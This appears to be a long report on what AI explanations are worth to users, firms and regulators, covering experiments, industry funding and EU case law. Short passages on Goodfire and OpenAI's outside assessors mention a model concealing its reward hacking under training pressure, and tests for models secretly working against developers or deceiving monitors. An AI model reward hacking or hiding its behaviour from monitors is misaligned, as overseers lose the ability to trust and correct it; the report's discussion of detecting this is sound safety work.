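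A bank could run a better experiment by giving its loan officers old applications and showing explanations to a random half of the officers. The bank would know about repayment only for loans it had granted, so the experiment could show whether explanations help officers avoid bad loans, but not whether they help officers notice when the model has turned down someone who would have repaid.

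## Do people want explanations enough to seek them or pay for them?

People often say they want explanations from AI systems, but many don't open one when it is free, and those who have to pay offer very little. Explanations may still be valuable, because people can misjudge what an explanation would do for them, and some have reasons not to want one. To tell these cases apart, it helps to know what an explanation should be worth to someone who cares only about making the right decision.

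### The value of an explanation to a decision-maker

In economics, the value of a piece of information is the expected payoff when deciding with it, less the expected payoff when deciding without it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply this idea to explanations. For a loan officer,

value = Σ P(z) × maxₐ E[u(a) | z] − maxₐ E[u(a)]

where z is an explanation the officer might receive, P(z) is its probability, a is a decision and u is the payoff. The first term is the average payoff if the officer reads the explanation and then makes the best decision in light of it. The second is the average payoff from the best decision without it. The two are equal if the officer would decide the same way whatever the explanation turned out to be.

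Suppose a loan earns the bank 10 if the borrower repays and loses it 20 if she defaults. An AI system flags an applicant whose risk of default is 50%, and the flag is equally likely to stem from a gap in her employment or from missed payments. Lending to her would lose the bank 5 on average (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20), so the loan officer refuses. Knowing which feature caused the flag would not change this decision, because the risk is 50% in both cases, so the explanation is worth nothing.

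Now suppose the officer knows that the applicant spent the gap in full-time training. If the gap caused the flag, her risk is only 10%, and lending earns 7 on average. If missed payments caused it, the risk is still 50%, and lending loses 5 on average. An officer who can't tell which it was should lend, because the average of 7 and −5 is 1. An officer with the explanation lends only when the gap was the cause, which earns 7 half the time, or 3.5 on average. The explanation is worth the difference, 3.5 − 1 = 2.5.

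This assumes that the explanation is faithful. The last two rows of the table show what happens if the explanation sometimes names the wrong cause, errors are equally common in both directions, and the officer knows how reliable it is.

| What the officer knows about the gap | How often the explanation is right | Payoff without it | Payoff with it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always | 0 | 0 | 0 |
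| She was in training | Always | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| She was in training | 80% of the time | 1 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| She was in training | 58% of the time | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An explanation that is right 58% of the time is more accurate than a coin toss, but the officer's best choice is still to lend, whatever the explanation.

The explanation in this example helps the officer by showing whether something they already know is relevant. It doesn't let them verify that the applicant will repay, which is roughly what Fok and Weld ask of an explanation. Guo and colleagues criticise the verification argument on similar grounds, because an explanation can help people make better use of their own information without revealing the answer. The same explanation can therefore be worth different amounts to two officers who know different things. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent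 Decision-making* (2025) accordingly measures the value a signal adds to the information that a person's decisions already reflect.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation is worth nothing to a perfectly rational person who already has all the applicant's data and the model's prediction. A program computes the explanation from those two things, so it can't contain anything new. Explanations help only because real people fail to extract everything from the data themselves. Guo and colleagues separate the theoretical value, the most anyone could gain by using the data perfectly, from the behavioural value, the improvement real people show. The behavioural value was close to zero when they reanalysed the review-sorting experiments by Bansal and colleagues.

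### Loan officers who would rather not know

The formula leaves out any wish to remain ignorant. Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, tested for one in an experiment with real loans, reported in *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026). Online participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender. In the registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), Chan planned to recruit 2,500 people, each of whom would approve one or both of two $10,000 loans to real borrowers. If a participant's response was drawn at random, it alone would decide the loans. An AI system had rated one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk, so following its advice meant lending only to the first.

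According to Altiorem's summary of *Preference for explainable AI*, some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others could receive $1.00 depending on repayment. Participants could then choose whether to see an explanation of the risk ratings, and some could also choose whether to see the ratings at all. The ratings and the explanation were both free. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% asked for the ratings but only about 45% asked for the explanation.

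Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to seek the rating, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The difference in avoidance was clearest when Chan told participants that the explanation might involve race and gender. It shrank when Chan described the explanation as purely financial, and nearly disappeared when an arbitrary detail replaced race and gender. In the registered plan, that detail was whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even. Chan concludes that these participants were wilfully ignorant, because they could follow the profitable advice with a clear conscience as long as they did not know that it penalised women or people who were not White.

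Participants had some reason to expect that knowing the basis for the advice would be awkward. When the explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's risk rating, they were 7.4 percentage points more likely to override the advice and treat the two borrowers equally. Altiorem's summary calls this a 40.6% increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to 26%. Most people therefore followed the advice even when they knew it was biased. Participants could also cut other people's bonuses. They imposed penalties worth 13.3% of earnings on those who had accepted biased advice with a bonus at stake, and the penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out about the bias.

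Wilful ignorance accounts for only a small part of the low demand, though. More than half of the participants skipped the explanation, and the repayment bonus raised that share by less than nine percentage points. Many of the others who skipped it may simply have thought it was not worth reading. It is also hard to know how a bank's own staff would behave. They have much more than a dollar at stake, which could make them more tempted to avoid the explanation, but the bank can require them to read it.

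### Undervaluing a useful explanation

Chan's second experiment took fairness out of the decision and measured what people would pay for an explanation. It used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method. As *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) explains, each participant bids for an item, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. Participants who bid more than the price buy the item at that price, and the others buy nothing. The bid determines whether people buy but not how much they pay, so they do best to bid what the item is worth to them. Someone who values an explanation at $2 but bids $1 will miss it if the price is $1.50, and if they bid $3, they may have to buy it for $2.50.

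In an experiment that Chan registered as *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), participants predicted whether a past applicant had repaid a loan, with a bonus that depended on being right. An AI system had labelled the applicant high risk, and participants could bid for an explanation, a single line naming the main feature behind the label. After the first bid, Chan told them that the applicant had spent a two-year employment gap in a training programme, and asked them to bid again. As Chan points out, the model had learned from data in which such gaps usually meant that the person had lost their job, so the label was suspect if the gap was behind it.

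In the worked example, learning about the training made the explanation more valuable to the loan officer. These participants were in much the same position, so their bids should have risen, but they fell by 25.6%. Bids rose, by 23.7%, only among participants whom Chan had taken through the logic in a short tutorial. The tutorial covered one case where the gap was the main feature and one where it wasn't.

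Perhaps participants thought the news about the training had already answered their question. They knew the gap was harmless but didn't see that this mattered only if the gap had caused the label. Everyone made the bids in the same order, so boredom could have lowered the second one, but the people who received the tutorial also bid twice, and their bids rose. The result suggests that a bank could be misled by asking loan officers how much they want explanations, because the officers who know most about their applicants have the most to gain from an explanation and may not realise it.

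The bids also show that people want explanations for reasons other than accuracy. The bids that fell by a quarter must have started above zero, and Chan planned to use the first bid to measure curiosity and the wish to feel in control. To isolate curiosity, Chan planned to have half of the participants bid for an explanation they would see only after locking in their prediction, when it could no longer affect their bonus.

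### Curiosity and discomfort

Demand can be much higher when people have nothing to gain or lose. In two experiments with 393 and 492 participants, Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, showed people an AI system's decision and let them open an explanation of it. Some saw a decision in a moral dilemma like the trolley problem, where someone suffers whatever the choice, while others saw one where only property was at risk. Uptake was high on average, and people who were curious or wanted to reach the correct view were more likely to open the explanation.

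People who wanted to protect the view they already held were less likely to look, especially when the AI system had decided differently from them. What they learned could not affect their pay or oblige them to do anything, so Hüholt attributes the avoidance to anticipated discomfort. This resembles the "ostrich effect", which Hüholt describes from earlier research, where investors check their portfolios less often when the market is down, although the information is free and might be useful.

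Surprise seems to have the opposite effect. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people's attention to explanations depended on how much the AI's contribution surprised them. In *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025), social media users wanted recommendations explained mostly when they were irrelevant or unfamiliar. This makes sense under the formula above, since an explanation is more likely to change a decision when the person and the system disagree. But disagreement can also be threatening. A loan officer may gladly investigate an odd risk score but avoid an explanation that might show their own judgement of the applicant was unfair.

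### What people pay, and what they say they would pay

*Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (Ben David, Resheff and Tron, 2021) measured willingness to pay for advice with and without an explanation. Its 449 participants ran a lemonade stand in an online game, using coins worth two US cents each, and chose how many cups to make each day. From the third day, an adviser recommended a number. One group saw only the algorithm's recommendation. Three others also saw an explanation of a few phrases at most. The shortest was "Based on data from lemonade stands over several years". A second version added the player's previous sales and market demand, and a third added that the algorithm was 90% certain. A fifth group believed the advice came from a human expert.

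At the end of the game, the researchers asked participants what they would pay to keep the advice. Those who had received explanations offered an average of 1.77 coins (3.5 cents), about three-quarters more than the 1.01 coins (2 cents) offered by those who had not. Participants did not offer more for the longer list of features than for the general statement, and Ben David and colleagues conclude that users often need only very general facts to accept a system.

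All the groups got the same recommendations, so the higher bids can't reflect better advice. Most of the explanations also didn't describe where the advice came from. The researchers had set the adviser to recommend exactly the number of cups that customers would want, except for one deliberate failure on the seventh day. People were paying for reassurance, and an explanation only had to be plausible to provide it. The explanations also softened the effect of the failure. The next day, use of the advice fell by 41% in the group without an explanation, compared with 16% among those who had seen the list of features and 21% among those who had seen the certainty figure. The certainty figure had at least warned people that the adviser would sometimes be wrong, but the list of features gave them no good reason to keep relying on it after the failure.

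König, Wurster and Siewert (2022), in *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI*, asked more than 1,000 Germans to choose repeatedly between personal AI assistants that differed in several features at once. This method, called choice-based conjoint analysis, measures how much of one feature people would give up to get more of another. Respondents valued explainability, but minor costs cancelled out its appeal. In an earlier version of the paper, König and colleagues conclude that consumer demand will hardly bring about explainable AI and that governments will have to regulate.

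Both studies found that people value explanations a little, so a 76% higher price is compatible with a benefit that minor costs cancel out. The percentage in the lemonade game is large because the starting price was tiny, and participants could name their own price, which gave them a reason to keep it low. In Japan, people who chose between AI assistants valued transparency above performance and sustainability, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI assistants offer challenging choice*. That might be a real difference between countries, or it might reflect the options on offer, because a conjoint study can only compare the features and levels its designers include.

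Surveys tend to give the most favourable results because respondents give up nothing by saying yes. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) asked people to compare two versions of a semi-factual explanation, which tells an applicant what could have been different without changing the outcome, such as "even if you had asked for a smaller loan, we would have refused". One version added another feature to help explain why the outcome would have stayed the same. Participants found this version more useful in 69% of the choices about approved loans and 80% of those about refusals. They did not have to pay or give up anything for the extra detail, so the percentages show which version they preferred, not how much they wanted either.

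Even a free explanation takes attention to read. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a test in which people who plan nurses' shifts broadly welcomed explanations of an AI system's advice. Eye-tracking showed that they spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding on, while their confidence and their acceptance of the advice did not change significantly. Interviews alone would have shown strong demand for explanations but not the reduced attention to the plan.

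Real payments are also an imperfect measure of an explanation's usefulness, because they reflect curiosity and reassurance too. Chan's second experiment shows that people can bid less for an explanation even as it becomes more useful. Low willingness to pay therefore doesn't settle whether governments should require explanations, but requiring them wouldn't necessarily make consumers better off. *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* models two competing firms whose customers have different preferences. Without regulation, the firms may settle on partial explanations, and the paper disputes the common belief that requiring full transparency makes customers better off.

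### What the person affected wants

If the loan officer wants an explanation, it is before making a decision. The applicant gets hers afterwards, so its practical value depends on what she does next. She might pay off a debt before applying again, correct a mistake in her file or try another bank. If she would do the same thing whatever the explanation was, it has no practical value to her.

*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) reports two conjoint studies, in which 216 and 960 Americans chose between a counterfactual explanation and a ranked list of the features that had mattered most. People preferred the list for online advertisements and approved loans. Counterfactuals did better for refused loans, as the researchers had predicted, but there was no significant preference for either format.

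Ramon and colleagues link the general dislike of counterfactuals to people's tendency to think more readily about what happened than about what did not. Most people who have just received a loan also have little use for a list of changes that would have led to a refusal. Respondents usually preferred six features to three, so the short explanations that designers favour may be too short. They wanted specific features for loans and general ones for advertisements, such as "sports websites" rather than the name of a particular site.

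However, none of the respondents had applied for these loans. They had to imagine being another consumer, such as "Vero", and say which explanation they would want. Ramon and colleagues accept that people may choose differently for others than for themselves, and someone who has been refused a mortgage might care much more about how to get one. Preferences also vary from case to case. In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021), 54 people ranked three types of explanation for 15 loan decisions. The type most often ranked second got between 13 and 35 second-place votes, depending on the decision.

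An applicant may want reasons even if she can't use them. She may be curious, or want to feel some control over what happens to her. The users in *To Explain Or Not To Explain* wanted to know how platforms had collected and processed their personal data, partly to feel safe. She may also believe that, as a matter of dignity, a bank that refuses her a mortgage owes her an honest reason. Willingness to pay is a bad measure of that last motive, because a poor applicant would offer less than a rich one for the same respect, and many people would find it insulting to have to pay at all. This is one argument for a legal right to reasons.

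Users' demand for explanations can also conflict with the interests of decision subjects. In Chan's main experiment, the people with most to gain from the explanation were the borrowers whom the AI system had marked down for their race or gender. These borrowers had no say in whether participants looked at the explanation. Participants with money at stake were the most likely to avoid it. If a bank withdrew explanations because few of its loan officers opened them, it would be ignoring demand from borrowers.

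## What do investors, companies and public funders pay for?

Individuals may offer only a few cents for an explanation, but in February 2026 investors put $150 million into Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally. Goodfire works with organisations that build or use models, rather than explaining decisions to people such as loan applicants. Studies of company practice have likewise found that firms mostly use explanations to check and improve their own systems.

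| Who pays | What they hope to get | Who receives the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Venture investors | Shares that rise in value | The company's customers, often teams that build models |
| Companies buying tools | Fewer faulty models and easier audits | Their engineers, and sometimes staff such as loan officers |
| AI laboratories | Models that behave as intended, and evidence that they do | Their own researchers, and sometimes the public |
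| Philanthropies | Less risk from advanced AI | Researchers, through published work |
| Government research agencies | New methods for public use, including defence | Researchers, and eventually the people who operate the systems |

### What companies do with explanations

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people from roughly thirty organisations. About thirty of the interviewees described how their organisations used explanations of individual outputs. The main readers were engineers and data scientists, who used the explanations to check models before deploying them. For example, a bank's engineers might find that the day of the week on which people apply strongly affects their scores, and then look for a fault in the data.

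The study lists eight examples from finance, insurance, health care and other fields. In five, the explanations went to engineers, and in the other three they went to specialist staff (loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators). One of the explanations given to engineers was a counterfactual from a model concerned with access to Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme, although counterfactuals seem made for people who have been refused something.

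Companies had several reasons for keeping explanations from the public. Explanations often contradicted the firm's own experts, sometimes because the model had picked up a correlation with no causal basis. Some methods were too slow to run while a customer waited, and others suggested changes that nobody could make. Companies also worried that outsiders could use explanations to infer private information in the training data. Many had never decided what they wanted explanations for. One research scientist recalled that senior managers had "strongly advised and marketed" explainability, though in practice it was sometimes only a formality.

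The sample was small and far from random. Most of the organisations that used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they were probably more interested than most in being open with the public, yet they mostly kept explanations in-house. Fiddler Labs, which sells explanation software, led the other twenty or so interviews, with data scientists who did not yet use such tools. A vendor has an interest in hearing that potential customers need its product, so those interviews are better evidence of what the data scientists wanted to do than of whether they would have paid for the software.

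Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *AI Transparency in Practice*, a report for Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. They surveyed 52 people who worked on making AI systems more transparent, and interviewed seven more. The main motive for this work was to debug models and make them more accurate. The motives people cited least were complying with the law and passing audits. One interviewee said that management would insist on transparency only if it became mandatory.

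Compliance mattered more to the financial firms in the earlier study, where every model had to pass an internal audit because of regulation. Their data scientists wanted explanations to help show that a model was sound. Whether firms want explanations for compliance therefore seems to depend on whether anyone enforces a rule, and the Mozilla survey came out before the European Union adopted its AI Act.

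Of the 19 people who answered Mozilla's question about whether they trusted the output of explanation tools, 12 distrusted it outright and 7 were sceptical or unsure. Engineers can still use a tool they don't fully trust, because they can test its explanations. If an explanation points to a suspicious feature, an engineer can change that feature and run the model again to see whether the result changes. A wrong explanation might waste an engineer's afternoon, but an applicant who gets it in a letter can't run the model and could try to fix the wrong problem.

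Some of the respondents also feared that explanations would help fraudsters. Partnership on AI's *Multistakeholder Approaches to Explainable Machine Learning*, an account of a 2020 workshop, points out that what firms call gaming is often the response an explanation is supposed to produce. An applicant who pays off a debt after a refusal and a thief who switches to smaller payments are both changing their behaviour to get a better score. A company that wants to help the applicant without helping the thief has to decide case by case what to reveal.

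More recent interview studies suggest that the old complaints persist, but the interviews are too few to show whether a larger share of explanations now reaches customers. Habiba, Habib and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies for *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (2024), and the practitioners disagreed about what explainability was and how to provide it. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed people who build language software and found that they were dissatisfied with current explanation methods and had trouble evaluating them.

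### From explaining models to monitoring them

The data scientists who spoke to Fiddler Labs also wanted to know when a model was going out of date. If interest rates rise, a bank may get applications from people unlike those in its training data, a change that engineers call drift. One organisation could already measure how far each feature had drifted, but wanted to compare this with how much the feature mattered to the model, because a small change in an important feature could do more harm than a big change in one the model hardly uses.

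Fiddler, founded in 2018 to sell explainable AI, now describes its business as observability, which means tracking models in use and warning their owners when something changes. TruEra, which also began with software for explaining models, made a similar move, and the data company Snowflake bought its observability business in 2024 for an undisclosed sum. Feature attribution is one of several components in products like these. An engineer who gets an alert can use it to find the likely cause.

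Price may have encouraged the change. LIME and SHAP are free, so a company that sells only explanations has to compete with them. Monitoring is easier to charge for because it continues as long as the model is in use, and because a bank can compare its cost with the losses from a model that fails unnoticed.

### Goodfire

Goodfire, a mechanistic interpretability company, raised $50 million in 2025 in a round led by Menlo Ventures. Lightspeed, B Capital and the AI company Anthropic were among the other investors. The investors quoted in Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* hoped for different things. Deedy Das of Menlo expected the company to help businesses "understand, guide, and control their AI systems". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of responsible development and called mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for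 making neural networks understandable and steerable.

Goodfire raised the $150 million in a second large round in February 2026, which valued the company at $1.25 billion. B Capital led the round, and the other investors included Salesforce's venture arm, DFJ Growth and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. It appears to be Goodfire's latest round.

Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced the deal, describes two main uses for its technology. The first, which it calls intentional design, is working out what a model is doing, debugging it, changing its behaviour and monitoring it in use. For example, Goodfire halved the rate at which a language model made things up by using signals from inside the model to guide its training. The model's users didn't have to read an explanation to benefit.

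Training that relies on signals from a model's internals could teach the model to behave badly in ways those signals miss. In the Google experiment described earlier, training that put pressure on a model's reasoning text similarly made the model less likely to mention its reward hacking. Developers who train on internal signals could therefore improve a model but weaken their means of checking it, so they would need to keep some checks out of training.

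Goodfire's other main use is scientific discovery, which means learning from a model something that scientists did not know. Goodfire studied a model that the company Prima Mente had trained on epigenetic data, which records chemical marks on DNA that affect how genes work. The study identified a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease, measurable signs that could help detect it. Here the explanation is itself the product, but its readers are biologists who want to learn about the disease, not why the model gave a particular patient a particular result.

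Neither funding announcement reports revenue. Both name the Arc Institute as a partner. The later one adds the Mayo Clinic, among others, and says Goodfire works "deeply and selectively" with the organisations it takes on. This approach suits a research company whose methods still need a lot of expert attention, but it doesn't show how many customers would buy the technology as an ordinary product.

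A company's valuation reflects what investors expect, not what customers have gained. Suppose an investor thinks Goodfire has a 5% chance of one day being worth $25 billion and a 95% chance of being worth nothing. Ignoring the years of waiting, that investor would value the company at 0.05 × $25 billion = $1.25 billion, even while thinking it will probably fail. Investors also bet on people. Work-Bench, a venture firm that has backed Goodfire since its first round, writes that its investment is rooted in "community & long-term conviction". It had known the chief executive, Eric Ho, for more than eight years and had invested in his previous company.

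In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation. OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while their staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI during the summer. According to the summary of the report in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable some other way.

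OpenAI's talks to buy Goodfire are better evidence of demand than a funding round, because OpenAI has its own models to debug and had just seen how expensive it can be not to understand them. But no sale took place, and the price might have covered much more than the technology. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher formerly at OpenAI. AI companies compete hard for such researchers, and buying Goodfire would also have kept its tools from OpenAI's rivals.

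### OpenAI's outside assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced partnerships with Goodfire and three other organisations. Under the agreements, staff from all four would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. The other three, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, test AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

Their assignments differ in who will receive the findings. Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's own researchers are the primary audience, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. He thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Bhatt and colleagues found a similar pattern seven years earlier, when explanations mostly went to the engineers who had built the model.

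Apollo will send a team of six for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and will publish two reports. Among other claims, it will examine whether a model's reasoning would reveal such behaviour, which depends on how well the chain of thought can be monitored. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce will run a six-week pilot to assess how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises independent findings for both the company and the public.

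OpenAI keeps some control over what the public will learn. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then tell readers how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms could leave readers with a conclusion whose evidence they can't inspect.

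Critics say the arrangement falls short of what OpenAI promised. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thinks conversations matter because employees can point out what assessors have overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

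OpenAI must approve the assessors' questions and sources, which puts them in a somewhat similar position to an auditor who sees only the explanations a bank has chosen. But the assessors will see far more than explanations, including unreleased models and training records. Goodfire also has competing interests, since Anthropic owns part of it and OpenAI recently considered buying it. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Goodfire's findings will be easier to trust if other researchers can reproduce them.

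### Public and philanthropic money

Governments and charities can pay for research that no customer would buy. DARPA's explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, aimed to develop methods that made models easier to explain without making them less accurate. It also aimed to help the people who worked with those models understand them, trust them to the right degree and manage them effectively. The programme was meant for users more than for engineers. These users included intelligence analysts, who have to decide whether to act on what a system flags, and operators of autonomous vehicles.

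DARPA's research teams tested their methods on people as well as on models. DARPA's 2021 retrospective reported that users preferred decisions with explanations to those without. Whether explanations improved users' performance depended on the task. Explanations could add little on easy tasks, and complicated ones could make performance worse because they took effort to read. Explanations were more useful when the AI system was wrong. The retrospective also concluded that different users need different explanations and that there is no universal solution.

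These results fit the experiments described earlier, in which preferences were a poor guide to performance. DARPA can reasonably claim to have helped build the field, since it paid for much of the early work. It did not show that explanations generally make people better at their jobs. Most companies went on using explanations for debugging, which suggests that DARPA's second aim was the harder one.

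More recent grants focus more on the inner workings of large models. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation gave $9 million to a project led by Northeastern University that lets academic researchers run experiments inside large open models, which most universities can't afford to host. In 2025 the funder Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months on technical AI safety research, with several kinds of interpretability among the topics it would support.

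Such funders don't need a product to sell. They mostly hope that published methods will help researchers detect dangerous behaviour before it does harm. That benefit is hard to measure, because success would mean that the harm didn't happen. The sums are also small compared with private funding. Goodfire's February round alone was more than three times as large as Open Philanthropy's planned spending on all technical safety topics. Companies that pay for most of the work can decide how much of it to publish, which matters to a supervisor or an academic who wants to check a claim about a commercial model.

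### Does explainability help to sell AI?

Vendors often argue that customers adopt AI sooner if they can understand it. Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI systems, tells executives that AI programmes they can't defend will "stall, face budget scrutiny, or require costly rework", while traceable ones reach production with fewer interruptions. This is a sales argument, but it is plausible, because a bank can't earn anything from a model that its risk department won't approve.

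Suppose a new credit model would save a bank $200,000 a month in defaults, and a $150,000 explanation tool gets it through internal review two months sooner. The earlier start saves the bank $400,000, which is more than the tool's price, even if no loan officer or applicant ever reads an explanation. If the review would have taken just as long without the tool, the bank has wasted its money unless the tool also finds faults in the model. The tool's value to the bank therefore depends mostly on what its reviewers demand, which may have little to do with what its customers want.

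Much of the evidence fits the rival view that buyers pay for performance and compliance, and accept explanations when they contribute to either. The people in Mozilla's survey mainly wanted more accurate models, the financial firms that Bhatt and colleagues describe had to pass audits, and Goodfire advertises fewer hallucinations and new biomarkers. As the previous section described, individual consumers value explanations but give them up to avoid minor costs.

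The two views overlap more than they seem to. A buyer may have to pay for explanations in order to comply with regulations, and a developer may use explanations to improve performance. The views differ when explanations change neither a product's accuracy nor its legal position. If explainability sells AI in its own right, customers should still pay more for the version with explanations.

There is little public data on whether explanations help sell AI models. The 2024 survey by British regulators shows that financial firms use SHAP and similar methods, but not whether these methods brought in customers or shortened approvals. Companies that advertise explainability may also have better products or more cautious clients, so comparing their sales with those of other companies would prove little. A vendor could run a better test by offering similar customers the same model at the same price,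 including explanations for a random half, and recording who buys, how long approval takes and who renews a year later.

Renewals would be the most informative of these. An explanation can help close a sale by being plausible, much as a few reassuring phrases raised the price of advice in the lemonade game. But after a year, a bank will have seen the model make mistakes and will know whether the explanations helped anyone find them.

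## What explanation does the law owe a person affected by an automated decision?

A company can decide how much explanation to give its engineers, but the law may require it to explain a credit refusal to the applicant. In the European Union, she can demand an account of how an automated system used her data. In the United States, the lender must give her the specific main reasons for the refusal, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under either set of rules, she may find it hard to check whether the explanation is true.

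### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her credit standing too low. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit scores.

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may still make them if, for example, a contract requires it or the person has explicitly consented, but she can then give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 lets her see the data a company holds about her and entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved"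 in such decisions.

These duties applied to Dun & Bradstreet even though it was not the firm that refused the contract. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice had held that calculating a score is already an automated decision if the firm that receives the score relies heavily on it.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind CK's score. The company challenged the order in court, claiming that the logic was a trade secret. It had told CK little more than that certain social and demographic data about her had "equal weighting" in the score. In 2019 a federal court found that giving her so little information broke the law, and its ruling became final. Dun & Bradstreet still told her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done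 enough.

CK then sued the city. The Vienna court noticed that the information she had received, including a score, showed very good credit, although the actual assessment was that she could not pay €10 a month. It asked an expert what she would need in order to understand the result. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To check the answer, she would also need other people's scores from the six months before and after her own. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required all this.

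### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

The Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. A company must explain to the person affected the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, in plain language, and clear about which of their data the company used. The company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not explaining.

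Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court reasoned from the purpose of the right, which is to let people contest decisions. If the bank in the earlier example sent the applicant all the parameters of a neural network, it would have disclosed the whole calculation, but she still wouldn't know what to argue.

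The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed her result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as "the bank would have lent to you if you had owed $16,000 instead of $20,000." But an applicant told only this would not learn that the model also used her income, or perhaps her address. A company that wants to be safe should probably give both the counterfactual and a list of the data used.

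The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement of faithfulness. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the one it had described, it had to explain how it had reached the real one. The judgment doesn't discuss particular explanation methods, but a lender that relies on LIME or SHAP could have trouble showing that its model applied the reasons these methods produce.

The Vienna court had worried that a company could give people false information if they had no way to verify it. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. CK can use the general right of access to check that the data about her are correct, but this won't show her whether the model used them in the way the company claims.

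The Court ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. It rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access where it would compromise a business secret, because the interests have to be balanced case by case. If its staff know how, an authority that has the formula can test an explanation that the applicant has to take on trust.

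*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on a consumer law blog, calls the judgment a first step because consumers still have no direct right to know how much weight an agency gives to each piece of data. More than five years passed between the final Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the judgment, which the court in Vienna then had to apply to the case.

### Decisions in which a person takes part

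The GDPR right is weakest where a model only recommends refusing a loan and a loan officer makes the decision, because the decision is not solely automated if the officer genuinely reviews the case. After the SCHUFA ruling, a score that largely determines the outcome may itself count as an automated decision, but the applicant would have to show how heavily the officer relied on it.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, is meant for decisions like this. It covers anyone subject to a decision that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, according to the text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the deployer, here the bank, to explain clearly what part the AI system played and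 the main elements of the decision. The explanation should include whatever the loan officer added.

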